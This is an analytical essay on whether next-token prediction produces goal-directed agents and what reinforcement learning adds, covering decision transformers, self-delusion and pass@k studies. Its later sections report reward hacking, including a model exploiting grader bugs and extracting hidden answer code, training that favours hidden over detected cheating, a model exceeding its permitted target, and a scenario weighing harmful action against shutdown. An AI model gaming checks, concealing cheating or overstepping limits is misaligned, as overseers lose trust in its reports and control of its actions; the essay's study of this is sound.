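Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed author. He trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average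 internal state for the first type of author, it produced statements that fitted that type 89% of the time.

The network as a whole doesn't produce consistent answers about anything in the encyclopedia, since a new sample may contradict the last one. People can still make it write like an author with consistent views.

Andreas finds the same pattern in a 2017 experiment on a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers never showed the network the star ratings, but one of its 4,096 units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Praising a product is a very modest goal, and Andreas says that such results cover only a small part of what people believe and want.

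### Why pretraining doesn't reward influence

The essay on simulators argues that ordinary pretraining gives a model no incentive to make text more predictable, because teacher forcing keeps the true text fixed whatever the model predicts. A model with that goal could steer conversations towards easy subjects.

Suppose that at some point in a document, half of writers begin a famous prayer and the other half a list of random digits. A good model has no loss on the prayer after the first token, but it has 10 bits of loss on the digits.

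| | Loss on the first token | Average later loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prediction, 50% for each | 1.0 bit | 5 bits | 6.0 bits |
| 99% for the prayer, scored on people's text | 3.3 bits | 5 bits | 8.3 bits |
| 99% for the prayer, scored on the model's own text | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits | 0.2 bits |

A model that favours the prayer scores worse in pretraining, because half the writers go on writing digits. Favouring it would improve the score only if training sampled the model's own text and scored the model on predicting that text.

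Pretraining rewards a transformer for calculating something at one position that helps it predict a later token. These calculations prepare the model for later text without changing that text. Pretraining therefore doesn't select for a tendency to steer the text, though a pretrained model could still have one once it starts generating.

### Asking a predictor for success

A predictor can still serve as an agent if someone uses it to predict the next action in a successful attempt at a task. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *Decision Transformer*. They trained it to predict the actions in recorded attempts, each written as a sequence of situations, actions and the total reward still to come. To use it, one enters a high total reward and carries out the actions it predicts. On Atari games and other standard tests, it did at least as well as leading methods that also learned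 from fixed records.

The essay on simulators calls this system a "supreme counterexample" to the idea that imitators can't beat their demonstrators, and says it was trained on random behaviour. That overstates the result, since Chen and colleagues used random data only in a toy problem. Other researchers later trained decision transformers on random movements by simulated robots, and these reached only 4% of the performance of those trained on expert data.

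Conditioning on success is a weak form of control, because a move's popularity counts as much as its quality. Suppose chess players choose a weak move 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose a strong move 10% of the time and win 90% of those. In 100 games, they win 45 with the weak move and 9 with the strong one. A perfect predictor conditioned on a win will therefore play the strong move 9 times in 54, or one time in six. It will win about 57% of its games, compared with 54% for the players it learned from and 90% for anyone who always plays the strong move.

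The predictor also wrongly predicts its own future moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who chooses three diamonds always wins, one who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anyone else loses. If players choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of all winners start with a heart.

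A predictor trained on these players and conditioned on winning will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always play two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and it makes such agents too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row.

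*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies another problem as the central limitation of decision transformers: trajectory stitching, or combining good parts of different records. For example, a tourist in one record might walk quickly to the station and then get lost, while a tourist in another wanders to the station and then goes straight to the museum. A planner that estimates the value of being at the station can join the two good halves. A model that has learned which actions accompany which total rewards has no example of a fast trip all the way to the museum, so it may fail to produce one when asked.

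### Successes that were only luck

Conditioning a predictor on a good result can also make it choose recklessly. Suppose it is trained on records in which half the people took a sure payment of 3 and half took a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone who received 10 had gambled, so if we ask the predictor for a payment of 10, it will gamble every time and receive 1 on average. If we ask for 3, it will take the sure payment and receive 3. More data of the same kind won't help, because the predictor already predicts correctly what people who received 10 did.

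*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, conditioning reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached doesn't change the probabilities of anything outside the agent's control. The gamble fails this test because its chance of paying out is 10% in general but 100% among people who received 10.

Their remedy sorts the recorded attempts into groups that reflect what the agent did but carry no information about its luck, then labels each attempt with its group's average payoff. In the example, every gamble would have the label 1, including the lucky ones, and a request for 3 would lead to the sure payment. On a gambling task where the best possible average was 1, this method scored 1.0 and an ordinary decision transformer scored −0.02. In Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, they scored 0.99 and 0.80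 respectively.

The problem is hard to see in many benchmarks because little in them is random. In an Atari game, a sequence of moves that worked once will usually work again. Repeating past actions is less reliable in conversations and car journeys, where more is random.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An expert's action often reveals something the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from records of the expert's games, without seeing what the expert was told, correctly predicts that the box the expert opens will contain the prize.

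When the model itself chooses, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it picks the first box, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the first box always held the prize when it was chosen in the training data. But half the time the model will find a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

The mistake can get worse over time. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have infection A or infection B. A doctor who has seen the test result gives the matching drug on 95% of days and the wrong one on the other 5%. The right drug brings an improvement on 80% of days and the wrong one on 40%. A model that has never seen the test result happens to prescribe drug A, and the patient doesn't improve. The correct probability of infection A is now 25%. But the model treats its own prescription as if the doctor had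 made it, so it counts the prescription as 19 to 1 evidence for infection A. This outweighs the 3 to 1 evidence against infection A from the failure to improve, and the model assigns infection A a probability of 86%. If it prescribes the same drug the next day and the patient again doesn't improve, that probability rises to 98%.

In Pearl's notation, the model uses P(infection | drug A) when it should use P(infection | do(drug A)). An action the model takes without access to the test result can't be evidence about that result. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." Choosing correctly therefore requires knowing which parts of the record the model produced and what the expert knew before acting.

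Douglas and colleagues suggest that something similar contributes to false statements by language models. A model without information about who wrote a research paper may output "Maxwell" as a guess. Its next input then contains a confident statement that Maxwell wrote it, and in human text such statements usually come from people who had checked. So the model continues as if Maxwell's authorship were established. This differs from the compounding errors that LeCun described, because even a perfect predictor of human text would do it. The delusion disappears when the record includes everything the expert relied on, but people rarely write it all down.

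### Retraining on its own successes

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training can remove the excessive caution. In each round, the model plays and then trains only on the games it won. In the first example, each round multiplies the odds of the strong move by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. In the card game, each later round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

| Rounds of conditioning on wins | Plays the strong move | Starts with a diamond |
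|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original players) | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
| 3 | 39% | 67% |
| 5 | 68% | 89% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.6% |

The theorem covers tasks of limited length that end in success or failure, and the starting model must give every action some probability. Under these conditions, the model performs as well as possible in the limit. A small model trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses scored 0.57 when it went first against a random opponent. Conditioning on victory raised the score to 0.71, and two rounds of further training on its own games raised it to 0.83.

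Their other experiment shows that a model can lose a delusion without gaining much skill. The model learned to open padlocks from experts who knew a code that changed partly from game to game. After it trained on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, a measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. It had mostly learned that it didn't know the code, and its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

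Someone has decided which attempts count as wins and discarded the rest, and that selection acts as a fitness function. This is true even though each round of training uses the ordinary log loss and the model could still be described as only predicting. The choice of what counts as a win matters, because retraining on attempts that paid 10 would produce a model that consistently gambles.

### Whether closing the loop creates goals

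Some researchers expect prediction to produce agency without anyone choosing a reward. Kulveit (2023) argues in *Predictive Minds* that language models fit the theory of active inference, except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. He thinks closing that loop could give a model a drive to make the world match its predictions.

The essay *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* lists ways a text predictor could become goal-directed. Developers could train models continuously or give them live access to the internet. Even without either, each new model trains on text that earlier models have influenced. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Students repeat the explanation, and it spreads into papers and blogs. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, it predicts those papers better, so training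 strengthens that computation. The essay concludes that later rounds of training will favour computations that pulled "the world of words in their direction."

This is a real selection effect, and it requires only next-token prediction. But it selects for whatever spreads, and something can spread without pursuing a goal, as a catchy tune does when people repeat it. The effect would produce a goal-directed system only if the computations that spread best chose their outputs in order to spread and changed tactics when one failed. That might happen over many generations of models, but the signal is slow and mixed with everything else people write.

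A commenter on the essay replied that the loop is already closed in a sense, because a model reads and writes the text in its context window, where users and tools also write. This is even more true of AI agents in 2026. But using a model in such a loop doesn't change its weights. When developers train models inside these loops, they usually reward the model based on the outcome, so we can learn little from that training about what prediction error alone would do.

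Another version of the argument, from 2026, treats language models as self-predictors. It defines an action as a belief that is more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. "I will pick up that glass" is an action if believing it reliably makes the hand move. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. Being hydrated would count, but the sunrise wouldn't, because it happens anyway. On this view, training and system prompts give a model settled expectations about itself, and tools let it make them come true, so it gradually comes to resemble an agent without having a utility function.

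The definition doesn't fit ambitious goals well. Most young athletes who hope for an Olympic medal don't expect to win one, so the medal isn't yet a goal in this sense. Under the proposal, such people have a strong bias towards believing they will win, which forces their beliefs about diet and training to fit. A bias that stays fixed while everything else adjusts functions as a preference, so this version, like active inference, probably just renames the free parameter instead of removing it.

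Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds the opposing view that imitating people differs in kind from choosing actions for their consequences. Someone who has overheard a hundred quarrels between neighbours can predict the next insult without saying it, because people choose what to say partly by its likely effects. A base model's predictions determine its output, so if it predicts an insult, the sampling program writes one. More accurate predictions would capture the quarrel better, but they wouldn't add a step for judging whether the insult is a good idea.

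The retraining example supports part of each view. Byrnes is right that the two rules are different, since the original predictor plays the strong move one time in six however accurate it gets. But successive rounds of ordinary prediction training can gradually produce a system that plays it nearly always, because a filter keeps the wins for the next round. A closed loop should therefore produce goal-directed behaviour to the extent that the consequences of outputs determine which ones are kept for further training. The important question about any particular loop is what determines that selection.

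### Evidence from language models

When a prompt describes a different character or setting, a model with a goal of its own should still act towards the same outcome, while a model that is simulating whoever the text suggests should change its aim.

Older results on models that learned by predicting text fit the second pattern. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model already had knowledge that it used or left unused depending on whose answers it was predicting. Even with the professor prompt, however, 42% of the answers were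 untrue.

The newer results come from models that developers trained further after pretraining, so they can't show what prediction does by itself. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini 3.1 Pro in artificial scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. Gemini often recognised that a scenario was artificial. It tended to avoid the unethical action when it suspected a trap, but was more willing to take it when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a game. Even when it believed it was being evaluated, it behaved unethically about 25% of the time.

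Defenders of the self-predictor view take this as a sign that Gemini continues whatever story seems most coherent instead of pursuing a stable preference. That reading is reasonable, but a system with stable preferences could also behave this way. A person with stable preferences may shoot people in a video game and never hurt anyone outside it, because the consequences are different. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to change the story while keeping the consequences the same.

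*The Artificial Self* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between taking a harmful action and letting its operators shut it down, which would end its work on the goal. The researchers varied the goal and, separately, the system prompt's description of the assistant's identity. Changing the identity affected the choices about as much as changing the goal did. So even after further training, an assistant's apparent determination to reach a goal depends heavily on the character it is given. The goal also made a difference, which would be expected whether the assistant was an agent or a good simulation of one.

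Comparing a base model with later versions of it would help to separate these possibilities. If the base model's aims followed the description and the later versions' aims did so less and less, the further training would be the likely cause. But base models often fail to stay on a task, so a fair comparison would also have to measure how well each version can do the task when the prompt makes success the obvious continuation.

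## What reward adds to a predictive model

Retraining a chess predictor on its own wins eventually made it play the strong move almost every time. Developers of language models do something similar when they reward correct answers, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The formula for the best possible result of this kind of training makes reward look like a modest addition to prediction, but it leaves out much of what happens in practice.

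### Reward as reweighting

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer x, π(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the answer's reward. Training tries to maximise

average reward under π − β × D(π‖π₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the best model is

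π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. The quantity that training maximises equals β log Z − β × D(π‖π*), and Z doesn't depend on π. A divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

Suppose the right answer earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the weight of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the base model finds that answer 1% of the time, its chance rises to about 60%. If the base model finds it once in a million attempts, its chance rises only to about 0.015%. A smaller β makes the penalty weaker and the change larger:

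| Base model's chance of the right answer | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. The replicator equation has the same form, with fitness multiplying each type's share of the population. Answers that earn equal rewards keep their relative odds, so if the base model tells one joke twice as often as another and people like both equally, the trained model will still tell it twice as often. Without the KL penalty, nothing in the objective preserves this variety, and they argue that maximising reward alone makes the model's distribution collapse.

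As β approaches zero in the example, the trained model's answers approach what we would get by keeping only the base model's right answers. This is the same as conditioning a predictor on success, so a defender of the prediction view could say that a rewarded model still predicts, but predicts good answers instead of typical ones.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best model without showing that training can find it. To learn that a one-in-a-million answer is right, a training program has to see the model produce it, and it may sample only eight answers to each prompt. A common method called GRPO then compares the answers with each other:

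advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them. When the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right answer, this happens in all but about 8 of every million groups.

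The formula also covers only one round of training. If developers started each new round from the model trained in the previous one, with the same reward and β = 0.2, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer would rise to 0.015% after one round, 2.2% after two and 77% after three. The model would still have to produce some successes in each round, but this becomes much easier as their probability rises.

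Because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, training on easy problems can make the solution to a harder problem more likely before the model has ever found it. An agent that acts in an environment also reads results that may not appear in any pretraining document.

In practice, the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) endorses the Bayesian reading but notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Some developers leave it out.

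### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at finding answers they could already find. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer has probability p of being correct, the chance of solving the problem is

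1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On a set of maths problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer training run:

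| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Much of the later training may have taught the model about those particular problems.

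The narrowing is less universal than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. With 256 attempts, models trained with three of them slightly beat the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test. These differences are too small to show that training created new abilities, but they don't fit the claim that base models always overtake trained ones.

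A bigger worry is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of the six it answered correctly.

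Their standard for validity may have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The programming results show the same trend and are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

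The researchers also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers. On two AIME problems, its log loss per token was low, comparable to its loss on its own more typical answers. This supports the idea that reward selected among answers the base model already tended to write, though two problems is a very small sample.

Distillation did raise the whole pass@k curve. A small model was trained by next-token prediction on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and it solved more problems than its base model at every k. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what the small model learned by prediction may have come from DeepSeek-R1's rewards.

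Whether raising a success rate from 0.1% to 90% creates an ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. If a student finds a proof once in a thousand attempts and can't tell which attempt is right, most people wouldn't say the student can prove the theorem. The base model's rare successes are more useful when a computer can check the attempts, as it can with many programming tasks. The pass@k results show that reward often makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, but they don't show that the base model already had a reliable skill.

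Longer training might change the result, since repeated rounds can make a very rare answer common. Yue and colleagues leave this open. In their longest run, coverage kept falling, although sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 helped a little. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum produces gains beyond the base model. A curriculum can help when a model has no successes to learn from, because practice on easier problems can make the first success on a harder one more likely.

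### Putting old skills together

Suppose a model can double every letter in a word and can reverse a word, but has almost never done one after the other. Asked to do both to "cat", it should write "ttaacc". Learning to combine the two steps reliably seems like more than reweighting old answers.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that language models can learn new skills through reinforcement learning by combining skills they already have. A note posted with the paper says that training on examples didn't teach the same general ability to combine skills. It also says that the pass@k advantage of the model trained with reinforcement learning may shrink on easy problems but widens dramatically on hard ones. Averaging results over easy and hard problems could therefore hide an ability that training created.

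Other experiments found less transfer. *OMEGA* (2025) rewarded models for solving maths problems that each needed one of two skills, and excluded problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that combined the two. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result if models need practice on combined tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks. For instance, an AI agent may know how to search a database and update a calendar, but still have to learn to use the search result to choose the right date.

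*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues. It used chains of three to five calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the model had already seen worked examples of two-calculation chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on the longer ones. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could do each calculation separately and received rewards for the chains. The paper acknowledges the tension with the earlier result.

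One explanation is that the models differed in how often they combined skills before training. If a model correctly passes a result to the next calculation half the time, it will complete four such steps in a row about 6% of the time, which gives reward some successful attempts to strengthen. If it manages each step only 1% of the time, it will complete all four about once in 100 million attempts. Both models may do equally well on the separate calculations, but only the first is likely to learn from a reward given at the end.

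So reward can extend a combination of skills well beyond the examples a model has seen, but it seems to need a starting point. Pretraining on varied text could plausibly provide one, because proofs and programs contain many steps that use earlier results.

### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a coming period in which agents gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. David Silver worked on DeepMind's Go programs, which became superhuman by playing games. Yue and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for the limits they found, which is to have agents interact repeatedly with an environment instead of submitting one answer for marking. They think such agents could generate experiences unlike anything in their pretraining.

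In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton described experience as a lifelong stream of sensations, actions and rewards. In his view, intelligence is changing one's actions to get more reward from the stream, and knowledge consists of statements about the stream, such as what will happen after a certain action.

Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a useful prior for this kind of learning, because the model will get some answers right and can then learn from its successes. Sutton denied that it was a prior. He said a prior has to be an initial belief about something true, and in text prediction there is no right thing to say because there is no goal.

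Sutton's objection is reasonable for a model trained only to imitate. But once a developer rewards correct proofs, there is a right thing to say, and the base model's probabilities become useful guesses about it. These probabilities are the prior, π₀, in the formula. If the base model finds a proof 1% of the time, training can reinforce those successes, whereas a program that picked tokens at random would practically never find a proof to reinforce.

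Sutton also argued from history that starting from human knowledge, though not necessarily bad, had always turned out badly in practice. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that researchers got locked into that approach and lost to methods that made better use of computing power. In Go, a program that learned without human games surpassed its predecessors. But Yue and colleagues point out that language offers vastly more possible actions than Go, so exploring from scratch is nearly hopeless. They also think the base model's prior limits exploration, since answers far from what the model would write are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

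Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, accepts part of Sutton's criticism but doubts two common examples of learning without human data. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports his reply that Go is a closed game with fixed rules, unlike the world. He also doubts that animals show pure reinforcement learning is enough, because evolution has already shaped a newborn animal's brain.

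In a post that MarketNews republished, Karpathy wrote that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn from examples of correct behaviour. But nobody is going to rerun evolution, and a network with billions of weights needs a great deal of information to set them. Internet documents can supply that information, and developers can then use reinforcement learning.

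Comparing pretraining to evolution explains well why a learner needs a starting point, but explains less well what that starting point contains. Evolution selected animals by the results of their behaviour, whereas pretraining selects weights by how well they predict text written by people. An animal is born with hunger and pain, which can guide its learning from the first day. Pretraining gives a base model a lot of information about hunger and pain, but developers still have to supply the reward that guides its further learning.

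Sutskever raised a similar doubt in his second interview with Patel. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may act as a value function (an estimate of future reward) that evolution built into people. He said a model might get something equivalent from pretraining, but that this wasn't obvious.

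In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone scores its final answer, and training then applies that single score to every step. With a value function, the model can learn before it gets a final score. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that abandons a line of reasoning after a thousand steps could learn at once not to start it.

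Sutskever added that anything learnable with a value function can also be learned without one, just more slowly. The difference could be very large. If a solution needs 20 correct choices in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will need about a million complete attempts on average. With a perfect value function that assessed each choice immediately, it would need about 40 tries at single choices. Patel objected that good value functions may be hard to learn for reasoning, where a wrong idea can still lead to the right one. Sutskever thought deep learning could learn them.

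He also said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, although his source was people on Twitter. Long attempts use a lot of computing power and teach the model relatively little. When a model succeeds 1% of the time, the result of one attempt provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. Using more computing power for reinforcement learning therefore doesn't mean that most of a model's knowledge comes from it.

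### What current systems can do

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts AI systems into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A system has to explore, work out the rules, discover what counts as winning and plan how to win. These abilities are close to what Sutton says language models lack, so GPT-6 Astra's result, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), is important evidence about his claim.

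Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the program ARC Prize uses to connect every company's model to the games. It lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

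Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should come next. In another test, where it could write and run programs, it built a model of a maze with moving guards. It also built a tool that compared its predictions with what happened. So a system based on a language model can predict the results of its actions, notice errors and change its plan, at least within a game. It does this without changing its weights, so it doesn't have the lifelong learning that Sutton wants.

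ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence). The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. But the result is still strong evidence against the view that a system starting from human text can't learn to act in unfamiliar situations.

Astra's performance doesn't show whether prediction or reward was responsible, because OpenAI used both to train the model. The harness also matters. At a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with another. The weights were the same in both runs, so neither pretraining nor reward can explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

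Even with full access to Astra, there might be no correct way to divide the credit between pretraining and reward. In the example where reward raised a model's success rate from 1% to 60%, removing the reward would lower the rate by 59 percentage points. Removing the pretraining would lower it by almost 60, because the model would be choosing tokens at random. These drops add up to far more than 60 points because each stage depends on the other.

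Researchers can measure what reward adds to a particular base model. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, 150 steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score on MATH500 from 34.5% to 74.4%.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Reward strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 100 attempts exploits a bug that makes the marking program accept a wrong answer. Both earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.2, the formula raises the rate of cheating to about 60% and the rate of honest success to only 0.6%. The model's measured success rate is now about 60%, but almost all of that comes from cheating.

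Evaluators face the same problem when they measure a finished model. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task didn't allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

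| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how one scores the same behaviour, and METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. The cheating does show that a high score can be poor evidence of the ability a test is meant to measure.

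A score can also judge a model's answer correctly but miss problems in its reasoning that developers care about. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined models rewarded for correct final answers. One test cuts off more and more of a model's written reasoning and measures how much the predicted answer changes. If the answer barely changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. Another test checks whether a separate model can work out the answer from the reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers alone doesn't ensure good results on either test, and it experiments with adding both measures to the reward.

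The choice of tasks can mislead developers in a similar way. Sutskever suspects that companies design training tasks to resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compares the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. Such training could explain why models do so well on difficult tests but still introduce a second bug when someone asks them to fix one, and then bring back the first.

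Punishing the cheating that developers detect may not stop a model from cheating. Suppose obvious cheating gets a reward of −1 and hidden cheating still gets 1. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of hidden cheating relative to obvious cheating by about 22,000. A model whose obvious cheating was initially 10,000 times as common as its hidden cheating would end up with hidden cheating about twice as common as obvious cheating.

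METR has a related worry that if later models misbehave much less in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection. It found some reassurance in how visible Sol's misbehaviour was and in OpenAI having detected and reported incidents itself. OpenAI has since reported a test of whether models given very difficult or impossible tasks go beyond the target they have permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but outsiders would need to look for less obvious violations to find out how far it extends.
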